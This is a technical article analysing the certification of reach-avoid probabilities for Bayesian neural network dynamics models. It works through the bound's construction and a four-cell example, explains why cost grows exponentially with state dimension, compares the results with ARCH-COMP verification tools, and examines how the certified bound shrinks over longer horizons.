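# Scaling certified reach-avoid probabilities for Bayesian neural network dynamics to more state dimensions and longer horizons

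## What is certified, and how the standard method computes it

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. Training uses data to update a prior distribution over the weights to a posterior, which favours weight settings that fit the data. The likely settings mostly agree in their predictions where data are plentiful and tend to disagree where data are scarce. The size of the disagreement indicates how uncertain the model is.

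This makes BNNs attractive as learned models of how a controlled system moves. The network takes the current state of a robot or vehicle and a control action, and predicts the state one time step later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next state produces a trajectory. An engineer can simulate many trajectories to test a controller, but this only estimates how likely the controller is to succeed. Certification methods compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the modelled system reaches a goal within a time limit without first entering an unsafe region.

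*Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard method for BNNs. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024) is a longer treatment that keeps the same bound and adds ways of choosing the controller. Full guarantees over many time steps have so far been limited to systems with a handful of state variables, largely because of how the method is constructed.

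### The model and the probability

The state at time k is a vector $x_k$ of n real numbers, and n is the state dimension. A puck sliding on a table has n = 4: two coordinates for position and two for velocity. A fixed rule, the policy $\pi_k$, picks the action $u_k = \pi_k(x_k)$. The next state then follows from

$$x_k = f^{w}(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + v_k .$$

Here $f^w$ is the network with weight vector $w$, and $v_k$ is Gaussian noise, independent across coordinates, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each. The spread of the weights represents uncertainty about the dynamics. More data would reduce this uncertainty, but not the disturbances that the noise represents.

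The model draws a new weight vector from the posterior at every time step, so the next state depends on the past only through the present state. This makes the process Markov and allows a calculation that runs backward from the final time.

The specification has three ingredients: a goal region G, a safe set S that does not overlap G, and a horizon N, the number of time steps within which the system must arrive. Every state outside both regions counts as unsafe. The reach-avoid probability from a starting state $x_0$ is

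$$P(x_0) = \Pr\big[\text{for some } k \le N,\; x_k \in G \text{ and } x_j \in S \text{ for all } j < k\big].$$

Only the path up to the first arrival at the goal matters. A trajectory that enters the goal at step 7 and hits an obstacle at step 8 is a success under this definition, so a designer who wants the system to stay in the goal needs a stronger specification.

Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success from state x when the clock already stands at k. This value function obeys an exact recursion:

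$$V_N(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x),$$

$$V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\int V_{k+1}(\bar x)\; p(\bar x \mid x, \pi_k(x))\, d\bar x .$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}_G(x)$ equals 1 if x lies in G and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}_S$ is defined likewise for S. At the final time, a state has value 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere. One step earlier, the value of a state in the safe set is the expected final value of its next state. Repeating this step back to time 0 gives $V_0(x_0) = P(x_0)$.

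The difficulty sits in the density p of the next state:

$$p(\bar x \mid x,u) = \int \mathcal N\big(\bar x \mid f^w(x,u), \sigma^2 I\big)\, p(w \mid \mathcal D)\, dw .$$

This is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible weight vector, each centred where the network with those weights maps the state. Because the network is nonlinear, the mixture generally has no closed form, even when the posterior over weights is Gaussian. Some methods of training a BNN return a finite list of sampled weight vectors, which makes the mixture a finite sum. This helps for only one backward step, because at the next step the integral contains $V_{k+1}$, which is already a complicated function of the state because computing it involved the network. The recursion also needs the value of $V_{k+1}$ at every point in a continuum of states.

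### Replacing the integral with a table

Wicker and colleagues compute lower bounds instead of the exact value. They divide $S \cup G$ into small boxes, or cells, and assign to each cell $q$ and time $k$ a lower bound $K_k(q)$ on the reach-avoid probability from every state in the cell. At time $N$ the bound is 1 for cells inside the goal and 0 for the rest. Goal cells also have the value 1 at all earlier times.

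For any other cell, the algorithm starts at time k with a threshold v, a value that the next state should attain. It draws a weight vector from the posterior and widens it into a weight box, which gives each weight a small interval. Bound propagation then pushes the whole cell and weight box through the network and returns a box in state space that contains every possible output. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) had developed this step in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* to test single predictions against small changes in the input. If the policy is a neural network, its action varies across the cell, so the algorithm first bounds the set of actions and then propagates that set as well.

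To account for the noise, the method picks a fraction η (0.99 in the experiments) and a width ε such that each coordinate of the noise stays within ±ε with probability η. It then enlarges the output box by ε on every side. All n coordinates of the noise stay within these limits with probability $\eta^n$. The method counts the remaining cases as failures, which slightly lowers the certified probability at every time step.

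Now comes the test. The algorithm looks up $K_{k+1}$ in every cell that the enlarged box touches, with 0 for anything outside $S \cup G$. If the lowest of these values is at least v, it accepts the weight box. Otherwise it rejects the box entirely, including any weights in it that would have done well. After many draws it makes the accepted boxes disjoint, adds up the posterior probability they contain, and sets

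$$K_k(q) = v \cdot \eta^n \cdot (\text{accepted posterior mass}).$$

For a Gaussian posterior with independent weights, the probability mass of a box has an exact formula. For a posterior made of sampled weight vectors, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) shrinks each box to a single sampled vector, which has its own probability.

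The general form uses several thresholds $0 = v_0 \le v_1 \le \dots \le v_{n_p} = 1$ at once and sorts the weights by how good a region they lead to. For a cell in the safe set,

$$K_k(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{i-1}\, \eta^n\, P(H_i).$$

$H_i$ is the set of weights that send every state in q, under every noise value within ±ε, to cells whose value lies between $v_{i-1}$ and $v_i$. The factor must be $v_{i-1}$, the bottom of the interval. The theorem on choosing policies in both reach-avoid papers uses $v_i$ instead, which cannot be right as a lower bound because it would assign a value of $v_1$ to weights that lead only to cells of value 0. With a single threshold, the lower interval contributes nothing and the sum reduces to the product above.

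Any threshold $v$ gives a correct bound, but some give a loose one. Wicker and colleagues set $v$ to the highest value of $K_{k+1}$ in a neighbourhood of the cell, a rule of thumb they found works well in practice.

### An example with four cells

In a one-dimensional example, the state x has a safe set from 0 to 3 and a goal from 3 to 5. Three cells cover the safe set: A from 0 to 1, B from 1 to 2, and C from 2 to 3. The goal is the fourth cell. The "network" only adds one uncertain weight w to the state, so the next state is x + w + noise. The posterior for w is Gaussian with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The noise also has standard deviation 0.1, which gives ε ≈ 0.26 for η = 0.99.

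Suppose the algorithm examines four weight boxes that lie side by side:

| Weight box | Posterior mass |
| --- | --- |
| 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.023 |
| 1.3 to 1.5 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.477 |
| 1.7 to 1.9 | 0.023 |

The computation starts at time N−1 with cell C and threshold 1, which only the goal meets. The box from 1.3 to 1.5 sends C to a range from 2 + 1.3 − 0.26 = 3.04 to 3 + 1.5 + 0.26 = 4.76, which lies inside the goal, so the box is accepted. The box from 1.5 to 1.7 is also accepted, with a range of 3.24 to 4.96. The lowest box fails because its range starts at 2.84, below the goal, and the highest fails because its range ends at 5.16, above it. The accepted mass is 0.954, so C gets 1 × 0.99 × 0.954 = 0.945. From B, all four ranges include states below 3, which have value 0 at time N, so B gets 0. A also gets 0.

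At time N−2, cell C keeps its value of 0.945, and the threshold for B is C's value at time N−1, also 0.945. The box from 1.3 to 1.5 sends B between 2.04 and 3.76, which touches only C and the goal, so it passes. The two boxes above it also pass, including the one that failed for C. The lowest box fails because its range extends down to 1.84, inside B, where the value at time N−1 is 0. The accepted mass is 0.977, so B gets 0.945 × 0.99 × 0.977 = 0.914.

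| Cell | Time N | Time N−1 | Time N−2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (0 to 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (1 to 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.914 |
| C (2 to 3) | 0 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Goal (3 to 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bound for B depends heavily on the threshold. If the neighbourhood of B had reached the goal, the rule of thumb would have set v = 1, all four boxes would have failed, and the bound for B would have been 0, which is correct but uninformative.

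A state at 0.9 moves to about 2.4 and then to about 3.9, so its true chance of reaching the goal in two steps is above 0.999, but the row for A gives it a certified value of 0. The bound assigns one value to the whole cell, and for every weight box, some state in A can move to B, which still has value 0 at time N−1. B's value is 0 because a state at its left edge almost never reaches the goal in one step, although a state near its right edge almost always does. With cells a tenth as wide and the same four weight boxes, the states between 0.9 and 1 would get a bound of about 0.48. In one dimension, this requires thirty safe cells instead of three.

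### Why the bound holds for every state in a cell

The proof works backward in time. Assume that the table is correct at time k+1, meaning that no state has a true value below the entry for its cell. For any state x in a safe cell q at time k, the true value is the average of $V_{k+1}$ over all weights and noise. Probabilities are never negative, so leaving cases out of this average cannot raise it.

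The bound counts only the cases where the noise is within ±ε in every coordinate and the weights lie in an accepted box. These cases have probability $\eta^n$ times the accepted mass, because the noise is independent of the weights. In each case the next state lies inside an output box that passed the test, so its cell has an entry of at least v, and by assumption its true value is at least v too. The average is therefore at least v times $\eta^n$ times the accepted mass, which is $K_k(q)$. This holds for every state in q, because bound propagation covered the whole cell. The table is correct at time N by construction, so by induction it is correct at every earlier time. The boxes must be disjoint, since a weight in two overlapping boxes would count twice.

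The method uses random sampling only to propose weight boxes. An unlucky run proposes bad boxes and gives a low but still valid bound. In statistical verification, by contrast, a bound holds only up to a chosen probability of error, as Wicker and colleagues point out in their work on adversarial robustness. However, for posteriors without a convenient formula, Wicker and colleagues suggest computing the mass of the boxes by Monte Carlo or numerical integration, and the result is then only as reliable as that integration.

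In 2021, Wicker and colleagues tested how conservative the bound is in three settings. In each, they simulated 100 trajectories of the learned model from starting states close to the goal and compared the success rate with the average certified bound for the same states. The bound was 0.444 and the simulated rate 0.738 for a puck in open space, 0.786 and 1.00 for a car among triangular obstacles, and 0.668 and 1.00 for a hovercraft. After they retrained the controllers specifically to raise the bound, the three bounds rose to 0.960, 0.855 and 0.971, against simulated rates of 0.986, 1.00 and 1.00. Because both numbers describe the same learned model, the gaps between them come from the method being conservative, apart from sampling error.

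### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the learned model and the approximate posterior that training produced, not to the physical system. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that if the posterior is wrong, for instance because the inference method was too crude, the certified probability may not match the true probability of safety.

The choice of inference method can change the certified bound substantially. Wicker and colleagues trained the BNN on the same obstacle course with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which represents the posterior by samples, and with variational inference, which fits a Gaussian to it. With policies learned in the ordinary way, the average certified bound was 0.212 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.399 for variational inference. Variational inference tends to understate uncertainty, and here its uncertainty about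 the dynamics was five to ten times smaller. A higher bound can therefore come from an overconfident model as well as from a safer controller, although some of the difference may come from the policies, since they learned each policy together with its own model. When they optimised the policies for the bound, the results were nearly equal, at 0.789 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.762 for variational inference.

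Drawing new weights at every step is also unrealistic. The laws that govern a vehicle do not change from one moment to the next, so one unknown weight vector that stays the same throughout a trajectory would represent them better. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, tried both options with an ensemble of networks. One variant picks a network anew at each step, and the other keeps the same network for the whole trajectory, on the assumption that the true dynamics are constant in time. For the step-by-step convention, Wicker and colleagues (2023) cite *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* by Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016). That paper begins with a formula that averages over the weights at each step, but its algorithm draws one weight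 vector per simulated trajectory and keeps it.

The two conventions can give very different probabilities. In the example on the line, the uncertain weight is a drift with standard deviation 0.1. If the weight is drawn afresh at each of 25 steps, the errors partly cancel, and the drift contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 to the final position. If the weight is drawn once and kept, the same error repeats at every step, and the contribution is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. A lower bound computed for fresh draws therefore may not hold for a single persistent draw, and the discrepancy can grow with the horizon.

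### Where the cost arises

The method computes a table entry for every cell at every time step, and each entry outside the goal requires its own round of weight boxes. If each of the n state variables has m intervals, there are $m^n$ cells, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the state dimension. For N time steps, Wicker and colleagues put the total on the order of $N \cdot m^n$ rounds. Running time grows only linearly with N, but N also affects the bound, because each backward step multiplies the previous values by the noise factor and by an accepted mass below 1.

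The remaining difficulty is the number of weights. The example had a single weight, and four boxes covered nearly all of its posterior. The network that Wicker and colleagues used for most of their puck experiments takes four state variables and two actions as inputs and has one hidden layer of 50 units. It has 554 weights and biases, so each weight box has 554 sides. Each side must be narrow enough to keep the output box small, but the boxes together must contain enough of the posterior to give a useful bound.

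## Cell counts and the largest systems certified so far

The number of cells grows so quickly with the state dimension that it usually decides which systems the method can handle. With m intervals for each of n state variables, the algorithm computes about $N \cdot m^n$ cell bounds, and for every bound it pushes some number $n_s$ of weight boxes through the network. The total number of propagations is about

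$$N \cdot m^n \cdot n_s .$$

A single propagation takes little computation. When it uses intervals, it takes as much as four ordinary passes through the network, according to Wicker and colleagues' 2023 paper.

Choosing the controller adds a factor exponential in the number of action dimensions. If the algorithm tries t values in each of c action dimensions, it has $t^c$ candidate actions for every cell and time step, so the number of one-step evaluations rises from $N m^n$ to $t^c N m^n$. The puck has two action dimensions, and Wicker and colleagues tried ten values in each, or 100 candidate actions. They report 6 hours to certify a given policy and 8 hours to choose one, a much smaller difference than a factor of 100 would suggest. This may be partly because the procedure for choosing actions only needs a score for each candidate and does not have to make weight boxes disjoint.

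### From four state variables to twelve

In the 2023 paper's main benchmark, a puck has to get past obstacles to a goal. For two of the three obstacle layouts, Wicker and colleagues list a policy grid of 35 × 35 × 5 × 5, or 30,625 cells, with 35 intervals for each position coordinate and 5 for each velocity coordinate. Certifying 50 time steps on this grid requires about 1.5 million cell bounds. The reported 6 hours on 90 logical cores amount to 540 core-hours, or about 1.3 core-seconds per bound.

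The certification grid was probably somewhat finer than the listed grid, which belongs to the learned policy and has only 25 × 25 × 3 × 3 = 5,625 cells for the Zigzag layout. Yet certification took about equally long for all three layouts, which suggests that they shared one grid. The stated cell widths are 0.02 for position and 0.08 for velocity. Velocities range from −0.5 to 0.1, so each velocity coordinate needs about 8 intervals. With 35 intervals per position coordinate, the grid would have 78,400 cells, and each bound would take about half a core-second.

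A puck in three-dimensional space has one more position coordinate and one more velocity coordinate, which multiplies the number of cells in the listed grid by 35 × 5 = 175. The extrapolation in the table assumes the same time per cell, the same horizon and eight bytes per stored entry.

| State variables | Cells | Time on the same machine | Storage per time step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 30,625 | 6 hours | 0.2 MB |
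| 6 | 5.4 million | 44 days | 43 MB |
| 8 | 940 million | 21 years | 7.5 GB |
| 12 | 2.9 × 10¹³ | 640,000 years | 230 TB |

These times are optimistic, because a system with more variables often needs a larger network and more weight boxes. Faster hardware does not help much, because even a machine a thousand times as fast would allow fewer than three additional state variables.

Coarser cells would reduce the count, but a useful cell outside the goal has to be small enough for a single step to carry every state out of it. Suppose instead that, whatever the weights, some state in the cell is still there one step later. Every output box then touches the cell itself. The cell has value 0 at time N, so every weight box fails at time N−1 and the value is 0 there too. This repeats at each earlier time, so the bound stays at 0 however long the horizon is. The puck's time step is 0.35 and its speed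 in each coordinate is at most 0.5, so it moves at most 0.175 per coordinate in one step. That is less than the width of a 0.2 position cell, so the puck would leave such a cell only if it started near the edge or if its velocity changed enough to put it in a different cell.

Shorter time steps require more computation. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps over the same duration. The state also changes about half as much per step, so the cells may have to be half as wide in every dimension. For four state variables, the computation can grow by a factor of 2 × 2⁴ = 32.

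The factor N is easier to reduce. If the policy does not change over time, each pair of cell and weight box produces the same output box at every time step, and only the table of values changes. The published algorithm draws new weight boxes at each step, but a fixed set would give an equally valid bound. An implementation could then compute each output box once, store it, and repeat only the lookups in the table of values. With 250 weight boxes per cell, the four-dimensional grid would require storing about 61 million numbers, which is easily feasible. This would remove most of the extra computation for a long horizon but would not reduce the factor $m^n$.

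### The reported cases

The table lists the BNN systems in the two reach-avoid papers. Where it gives two bounds, the first is for a policy learned in the ordinary way and the second is for a policy optimised to raise the bound.

| Paper and system | State variables | Property | Certified horizon | Average lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021, kinematic car among triangles | 3 | reach-avoid | not stated | 0.786; 0.855 |
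| 2021, puck in open space | 4 | reach | 30 | 0.444; 0.960 |
| 2021, puck with one obstacle | 4 | reach-avoid | not stated | not stated |
| 2021, hovercraft | 5 | reach-avoid | not stated | 0.668; 0.971 |
| 2021, ball robot | 8, some undivided | reach | not stated | not stated |
| 2021, car robot | 23, some undivided | not moving away from the goal | 1 | not stated |
| 2023, puck, three layouts | 4 | reach-avoid | 50 | 0.19 to 0.21; 0.60 to 0.79 |
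| 2023, puck in more dimensions | "48" | reaching a nearby goal | 1 | about 0.5 |

The hovercraft's state dimension is uncertain because Wicker and colleagues list five state variables in their parameter table, but their equations of motion contain only four (three for position and one for heading).

Both papers also list horizons unrelated to certification. The 2021 parameter table has a "Time Horizon" column with values from 3 to 10, which are the numbers of steps planned ahead when choosing actions during training, using the sampling method of Chua and colleagues. The certified horizon of 30 steps, for the puck in open space, appears only in the text. The 2023 paper has a similar column with values of 25, 45 and 35, which are the maximum lengths of training trajectories, while the certification covered 50 steps.

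The averages in the two papers measure different things. The 2021 averages cover only selected starting states near the goal, where high bounds are easiest to get. The results were weaker farther away. For the puck with one obstacle, the states directly behind the obstacle got a bound of 0, although simulated trajectories from there reached the goal safely. For the kinematic car, the large triangles made the bounds very conservative over much of the space.

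The averages in the 2023 paper cover all states. Wicker and colleagues also report coverage, the share of states with a bound above 0. The last column gives the average over only those states, calculated by dividing the average bound by the coverage. Layout V1 has one obstacle between the start and the goal, V2 adds two more that block off one side, and Zigzag has five interleaved triangles.

| Layout and policy | Average bound | Coverage | Average where nonzero |
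| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V1, learned | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.33 |
| V1, optimised | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.98 |
| V2, learned | 0.192 | 0.484 | 0.40 |
| V2, optimised | 0.597 | 0.624 | 0.96 |
| Zigzag, learned | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.98 |
| Zigzag, optimised | 0.710 | 0.910 | 0.78 |

The three learned policies have almost the same average bound, but their bounds are distributed differently across states. In V1, most states have a bound above 0, but it is usually low. In Zigzag, four in five states have no guarantee, and the rest have a very high bound. Optimising the Zigzag policy extended the guarantee to most of the state space, but lowered the average nonzero bound because the newly covered states have lower bounds.

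Optimisation raised the average bounds by factors of 3.1 to 3.8. The paper's introduction mentions bounds eight to nine times higher, which these results do not support. In simulation, the learned policies succeeded in 79% to 82% of 500 trajectories and the optimised ones in 94% to 100%. Even a good policy can leave much of the space uncertified. In V2, the optimised policy succeeded 94% of the time, but 38% of states had a bound of 0.

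Some of these averages seem too high for the formula. A state outside the goal loses a factor of $\eta^n$ at every step, so with the stated η = 0.99 and n = 4, its bound is at most 0.99⁴ = 0.961, and lower if it needs several steps. The optimised V1 policy nevertheless averages 0.976 over the states with a nonzero bound. Goal cells, which have a bound of 1, could explain this only if they made up at least 40% of those states. The hovercraft's 0.971 is also above the limit for states outside the goal, which is 0.961 for four variables and 0.951 for five. Either the averages include a large share of goal cells or the experiments did not apply the noise factor as written. If the experiments left it out, the reported numbers are somewhat too high to count as guarantees for the model with noise.

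### The 23- and 48-dimensional results

The abstract of the 2021 paper mentions certification for problems of more than ten dimensions, and the text describes a 25-dimensional car, a simulated robot with two independently driven wheels. The parameter table lists 23 state variables and two controls, so the 25 may be the number of inputs to the network. Splitting each state variable into just two intervals would produce 2²³, or 8.4 million, cells, and five intervals would produce about 10¹⁶. Wicker and colleagues write that the explosion in the number of cells prevented them from easily handling reach properties for this robot.

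They certified a one-step property instead, a probabilistic version of forward invariance. In control theory, a set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. For the car, the policy counts as safe in a state if its action does not move the car away from the goal at the next step. Checking this takes much less computation because the algorithm compares each output box with a region fixed in advance. It therefore needs no table of values for later times and can examine a few cells without computing the others.

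This one-step guarantee does not imply that the car will reach the goal. A car that stands still satisfies the property at every step, and a car that drives straight at the goal can satisfy it while heading for an obstacle. If the one-step bound is p in every state that the system might visit, the probability of N successes in a row is at least $p^N$, which is about one in a billion for p = 0.5 and N = 30. To guarantee 30 successes in a row with probability 0.9, p would have to be at least 0.9965. This also requires checking the bound in every state that the system might visit, which in general means dividing the space into cells again.

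The 48-dimensional result has the same limitation. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues extend the puck to more spatial dimensions and move the goal at each step, so that a series of nearby goals leads the puck to the final one. The algorithm then has to consider only the cells the puck can reach in one step. The bound is still about 0.5 at 48 dimensions, but it falls quickly as dimensions are added. Wicker and colleagues say that certifying the whole state space is computationally infeasible beyond the four dimensions of their main experiments.

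It is unclear what the number 48 refers to. The appendix describes the extended puck by 3n values: n positions, n velocities and n actions. There are 32 state variables if 48 is the total, 48 if it covers only positions and velocities, and 96 if it is the number of spatial dimensions. With η = 0.99, the noise factor alone would limit the bound to 0.72, 0.62 or 0.38 respectively. If the experiment applied the noise factor, a bound of 0.5 would rule out 96 state variables. In the other two cases, much of the drop to 0.5 would come from the noise factor, and a larger η could recover some of it but would widen the output boxes.

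The one-step results show that bound propagation can give nonzero bounds for networks with dozens of inputs, but they provide no evidence about long horizons in high dimensions.

### Leaving some dimensions undivided

For the ball and car robots, Wicker and colleagues divided only the state variables they judged safety-critical, which excluded, for example, the direction of the car's main sensor. The amount of computation then grows exponentially only with the number of divided variables. With 35 intervals per variable, dividing three of the ball robot's eight variables would take 42,875 cells, compared with about 2 × 10¹² for all eight.

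The paper does not explain how the algorithm treats the undivided variables, and the usefulness of the resulting guarantee depends on this. Each cell could span the full range of such a variable. The proof from the previous section would still work, and the bound would hold for every value in the range. However, the algorithm would have to propagate the entire range through the network, which can make the output box very wide.

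The kinematic car's obstacles and goal depend only on position, but its heading determines where it moves next. If a cell includes every heading, its output box includes movement in every direction, and the algorithm cannot establish that the car gets closer to the goal unless the policy compensates for the heading and the bounds are tight enough to capture this. Leaving a variable undivided works well only if it has little influence on how the divided variables change. A sensor's direction may meet this condition, but a variable can be absent from the specification and still fail it.

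The other option is to fix the undivided variable at one value or restrict it to a narrow interval. The output boxes stay small, but the bound covers only that slice of the state space. The variable may leave the slice after one step, and the table of values then doesn't apply to the new state. This is acceptable for a one-step property, but a multi-step guarantee would also need a proof that the system stays in the slice.

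The ball robot is the only reported BNN case with more than five state variables and a property that spans more than one step. Wicker and colleagues report good lower bounds for part of its state space but give no average, coverage or horizon, so the result is weak evidence that the method works in eight dimensions.

### Systems with known dynamics

If Bayesian weights were the main obstacle, similar methods should reach much larger systems when the equations of motion are known. This can be checked against results from ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition in which developers run verification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents the results for stochastic models, a category that did not run in 2024. The table shows results from three tools. IntervalMDP.jl replaces the system with a finite model and bounds each transition probability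 by an interval. AMYTISS also builds a finite model, and SySCoRe can first reduce the number of variables.

| System | Dynamics | Variables | Tool | Cells | Highest probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van der Pol oscillator | nonlinear | 2 | IntervalMDP.jl | 2,500 | 0.47 |
| Simplified vehicle | nonlinear | 3 | AMYTISS | not stated | about 0.99 |
| Full vehicle | nonlinear | 7 | IntervalMDP.jl | 157,500 | 0 |
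| Anaesthesia | piecewise linear | 3 | IntervalMDP.jl | 4,800 | 0.9998 |
| Building temperature | affine | 7 | IntervalMDP.jl | 4.9 million | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Building temperature, reduced to 2 variables | linear or affine | 7 | SySCoRe | 9 million | 0.973 |

The bound can be weak for other states even when the maximum is high. For the anaesthesia model, the best state has a bound of 0.9998, but the average is 0.34.

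The full vehicle is the closest match to a high-dimensional BNN problem, because its dynamics are nonlinear and the tool worked with all seven variables. IntervalMDP.jl ran for about 30 hours and returned a bound of 0. The immediate reason was that no cell fitted entirely inside the target region, so the finite model could not guarantee arrival. Aligning the position cells with the target would fix this particular failure. But the grid had only five to seven intervals per variable, and ten intervals per variable would require 10 million cells, 63 times as many.

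A grid over all the variables also failed on the building model, despite its simpler dynamics. The task was to keep one room within half a degree of 20 °C for six time steps. Using between 8 and 15 intervals per variable, IntervalMDP.jl computed a lower bound below 10⁻¹⁰ everywhere and an upper bound close to 1, so the result gives practically no information about the true probability.

SySCoRe did far better on what is meant to be the same problem, although Abate and colleagues note that implementations disagree about the exact equations. It approximated the seven-variable model with a two-variable one, bounded the mismatch between them and divided only the smaller model into cells. The computation took 71 seconds and gave a peak probability of 0.973. With longer horizons, the peaks were 0.962 and 0.954. A two-variable model can work here because the dynamics are linear or affine and the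 specification concerns a single temperature. Learned networks generally lack such simple structure.

The competition's benchmark list also includes a chain of integrators with 50 variables, but in 2025 the tools ran versions with two and three. A model of a sewage facility has 11 continuous variables but only one random variable, so computing its probability takes far less work than 11 dimensions would suggest. PRoTECT, a tool that searches for a polynomial certificate and needs no grid, handled safety problems with one to four variables, most of them within seconds. Its four-variable result is a confidence of 0.999 that a building with its control input switched off stays within temperature limits. However, the printed set of starting temperatures lies outside the state space, so the competition report may contain an error.

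*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Bu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) lists StochasticBarrier.jl, a tool designed for stochastic systems, as verifying a controller model with 21 variables in under three seconds. For this competition category, the tool's developers adapted it to deterministic models, in which each transition is either possible or impossible. The computation therefore involves no probabilities, so the result is not progress on certifying reach-avoid probabilities.

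For general nonlinear systems, the 2025 tools did not get beyond the four state variables of the BNN puck, even when the equations were known. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to build a finite model typically grows exponentially with the number of state and input variables. The grid is the main obstacle to handling more state variables, whether or not the model is Bayesian.

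The Bayesian weights do increase the computation per cell. On the seven-variable building model, IntervalMDP.jl took about 0.2 milliseconds per cell and time step, including the choice among eight control inputs. That is less than 2 milliseconds of processor time even if all eight threads of its desktop processor were busy, compared with 0.5 to 1.3 seconds for the BNN puck. The hardware and the problems differ, but the gap is a factor of several hundred. Eliminating this gap would make the four-variable puck much faster to certify, but on the puck's grid the time saved would allow only about two more state variables.

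## How the bound shrinks with each added time step

Running time grows linearly with the number of steps, but the certified probability usually falls as the goal gets farther away. In the four-cell example, cells C, B and A are one, two and three steps from the goal, and their bounds are 0.945, 0.914 and 0.884. Each added step multiplies the bound by about 0.967, the product of 0.99 for the noise and 0.977 for the accepted weights. The true probability of reaching the goal within three steps is above 0.999 from every state in A, so nearly all of this decline comes from the method.

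### Real risk and lost precision

In other problems, part of the decline is real. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a system that must stay inside a bounded region runs some risk at every step. Suppose the region has width L in one coordinate and the noise has standard deviation σ. Even if the controller aims for the exact middle, the chance of being inside after the next step is at most

$$2\Phi\big(L/(2\sigma)\big) - 1,$$

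where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is below 1, so the probability of staying inside for N steps tends to zero as N grows. No correct certification method can avoid this.

How fast the bound shrinks depends on the dynamics. If the region has width L = 2 and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, a system that a controller returns to the middle at every step has only about a 10⁻²³ chance of leaving the region at each step. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) uses a test case with the same width and noise but no controller. The state starts within 0.1 of the middle, and each step adds new noise to it. If it starts exactly in the middle, the probability that it has stayed in the region throughout is about 0.96 after 20 steps, 0.73 after 50, 0.42 after 100 and 0.14 after 200.

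In a reach-avoid problem, a trajectory that has safely reached the goal counts as a success whatever happens afterward. If the policy does not change over time, a longer horizon therefore cannot lower the true probability of success, because every trajectory that succeeds within 50 steps also succeeds within 60. In another example from Chen and colleagues, each step multiplies the state by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5. The state starts at −0.9, the safe set runs from −1 to 1, and the goal runs from −0.6 to 0.6. The first step takes the state into the goal with probability 0.58 and out of the safe set with probability 0.19. The probability of having reached the goal safely rises to 0.72 after two steps and 0.7708 after fifty.

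The probability of leaving the safe set within those fifty steps is 0.2321. The two figures add up to slightly more than 1 because about 0.3% of trajectories reach the goal and leave the safe set afterwards, which still counts as success.

The certified bound can fall when the horizon gets longer, even though the true reach-avoid probability cannot. The rule of thumb sets the threshold to the highest value near a cell. If a neighbouring cell's value rises at an earlier time step, the threshold rises too, and weight boxes that used to pass may all fail. If the policy does not change over time, the drop can be avoided by keeping a cell's entry from the next time step whenever the new entry is lower. The kept entry is still a valid bound because extra time cannot lower the true probability.

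### Counting rare noise as failure

With η = 0.99, the method counts noise beyond 2.58 standard deviations in any coordinate as a failure, which limits the bound of every cell outside the goal to $\eta^n$. If none of a cell's output boxes fits entirely inside the goal, each box touches at least one cell whose own value is at most $\eta^n$. The algorithm uses the lowest value it finds, so the bound is then at most $\eta^{2n}$. Repeating the argument gives a ceiling of

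$$\eta^{nj}$$

for a cell whose output boxes need j steps to get entirely inside the goal. No choice of policy, posterior or grid can raise a bound above this ceiling. The table shows it for η = 0.99.

| State variables | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.669 | 0.134 |
| 8 | 0.923 | 0.448 | 0.018 |
| 12 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.002 |

The ceiling on the bound depends on how many steps a state is from the goal, not on the horizon N, so a state ten steps away has the same ceiling for N = 10 as for N = 50.

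The ceiling greatly overstates the danger from noise. With four state variables, at least one noise coordinate lies outside the interval in about 4% of steps. Over fifty steps, this happens at least once with probability 0.87. The noise is usually only a little outside the interval, so a real trajectory would often continue without trouble.

A wider interval removes most of the loss. Let δ be the total loss the user is willing to accept. A trajectory of N steps contains nN noise components. If each one falls outside its interval with probability δ/(nN), the probability that at least one does is at most δ. For n = 4, N = 50 and δ = 0.01, each component may fall outside with probability 0.00005, which requires an interval of ±4.06 standard deviations. Then η = 0.99995, and the ceiling at fifty steps rises from 0.134 to 0.990.

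The interval widens slowly as state variables and time steps are added, because Gaussian tails are thin. An interval of $\pm\sqrt{2\ln(nN/\delta)}$ standard deviations is always enough, and the exact requirement is somewhat smaller. For 12 state variables and 500 steps, it is ±4.79 standard deviations.

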